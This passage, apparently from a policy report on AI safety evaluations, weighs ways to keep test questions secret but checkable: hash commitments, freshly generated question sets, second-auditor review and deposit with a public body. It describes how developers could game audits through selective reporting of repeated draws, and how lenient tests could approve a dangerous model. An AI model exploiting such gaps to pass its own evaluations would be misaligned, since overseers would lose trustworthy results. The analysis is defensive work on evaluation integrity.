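4. When the test retires, the owner publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that it matches.

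The main expense is replacing the questions, since calculating the hash costs almost nothing. If each question costs $500 to write and check, a new set of 200 every year would cost $100,000, or $10,000 per audit if ten audits shared it.

The main weakness is delay. If the owner publishes the questions a year later and half turn out to be faulty, the model has already been on sale for a year. A matching hash also doesn't show that the questions were good or that no developer had seen them. A dishonest owner could register several versions of a test and later reveal only the one that suits it, so the register should link each audit to a single hash in advance.

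Hashing each question separately, with its own random number, would reduce the delay. If a developer disputed 12 questions, the owner could reveal those 12 to an arbitrator or the public and keep the other 188 in use.

### Drawing new questions from a public procedure

An owner doesn't have to protect old questions if it can produce new ones for every audit. The owner publishes the program that generates the questions, and the developer submits its final model. Someone then draws a random number in public, and the program uses it to produce a set that nobody has seen. A simpler method is to use material that appeared after the model finished training. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects newly published programming problems and records their dates.

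This design is cheap to run because a program can make thousands of questions, and anyone can inspect how it makes them. But developers can also use the program to train their models, and if it only changes the names and numbers in 50 templates, a model can learn the templates. The design is also poorly suited to tests whose questions an expert must write, including most tests of dangerous biology.

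When each test uses new questions, the result depends partly on which questions are drawn. Suppose the pass mark is 82% and a model's true rate is 78%. On 200 random questions, the model has about a 10% chance of passing. If the developer can ask for ten separate draws and report only the best, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 65%. Private testing on Chatbot Arena allowed the same selective reporting. The regulator should limit the number of attempts and combine the results of all of them.

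Different draws may also vary in difficulty, which is unfair to whoever gets a hard one. Running a few older models on every new draw would show how hard it is, but would take some extra computing.

### Review by a second auditor

A second auditor can check secret questions without publishing them. It signs a confidentiality agreement, reads a sample of the questions and answers, and compares them with the log of what the model did. Sampling works well if faults are common. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of 50 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one. If three experts each spend an hour on every question in that sample and charge $150 an hour, the review costs $22,500.

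SWE-bench Verified shows that reading questions in advance isn't enough to catch the flawed ones. Three engineers approved every problem in it, and six engineers later rejected at least 82. The six reviewed only problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, so test results had already narrowed their search. A second auditor should therefore do most of its work after the test.

An audit of the tests should also look at the answers that passed. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model had struggled with, so it had little chance of finding tests that were too lenient. In a safety evaluation, a lenient test is worse than a strict one because it can approve a dangerous model. The developer will complain about tests that are too strict but has no reason to report lenient ones.

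Each additional person who reads the questions could leak them, and two auditors with similar training may overlook the same faults. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining confidentiality agreements with technical and physical protection, including secure hardware and on-site work. They mainly aim to protect developers' models from evaluators, but the same precautions would protect an owner's questions. These precautions would also raise costs, and small audit firms may not have a secure room.

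### Deposit with a public body

The owner of a test whose questions are too dangerous to publish can deposit a complete copy of it with a government body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. The copy should include the answers, the scaffold, the scoring program and the model that judges the answers. Officials could then rerun an audit if they doubted the result, or find out after an accident why the test had missed the danger. A deposit would also keep the test available if its owner went bankrupt or an AI developer bought it.

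The body would need secure computers and staff with the right clearances. Three specialists at $200,000 a year each would cost $600,000, not including equipment. That is a lot for one test but reasonable for a national collection. Theft is the larger risk, since a single break-in could expose the most dangerous questions from every owner. The body should keep the biological and cyber material offline and give each employee access only to the tests they work on. Owners will also want a clear exemption from freedom of information requests.

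A deposited test can also be useless. Staff may file it without opening it, and a scoring program that sends every answer to a company's online model will stop working when the company retires that model. Before a regulator accepts a deposit, its staff should use the files to repeat a past audit and check that they get nearly the same score.
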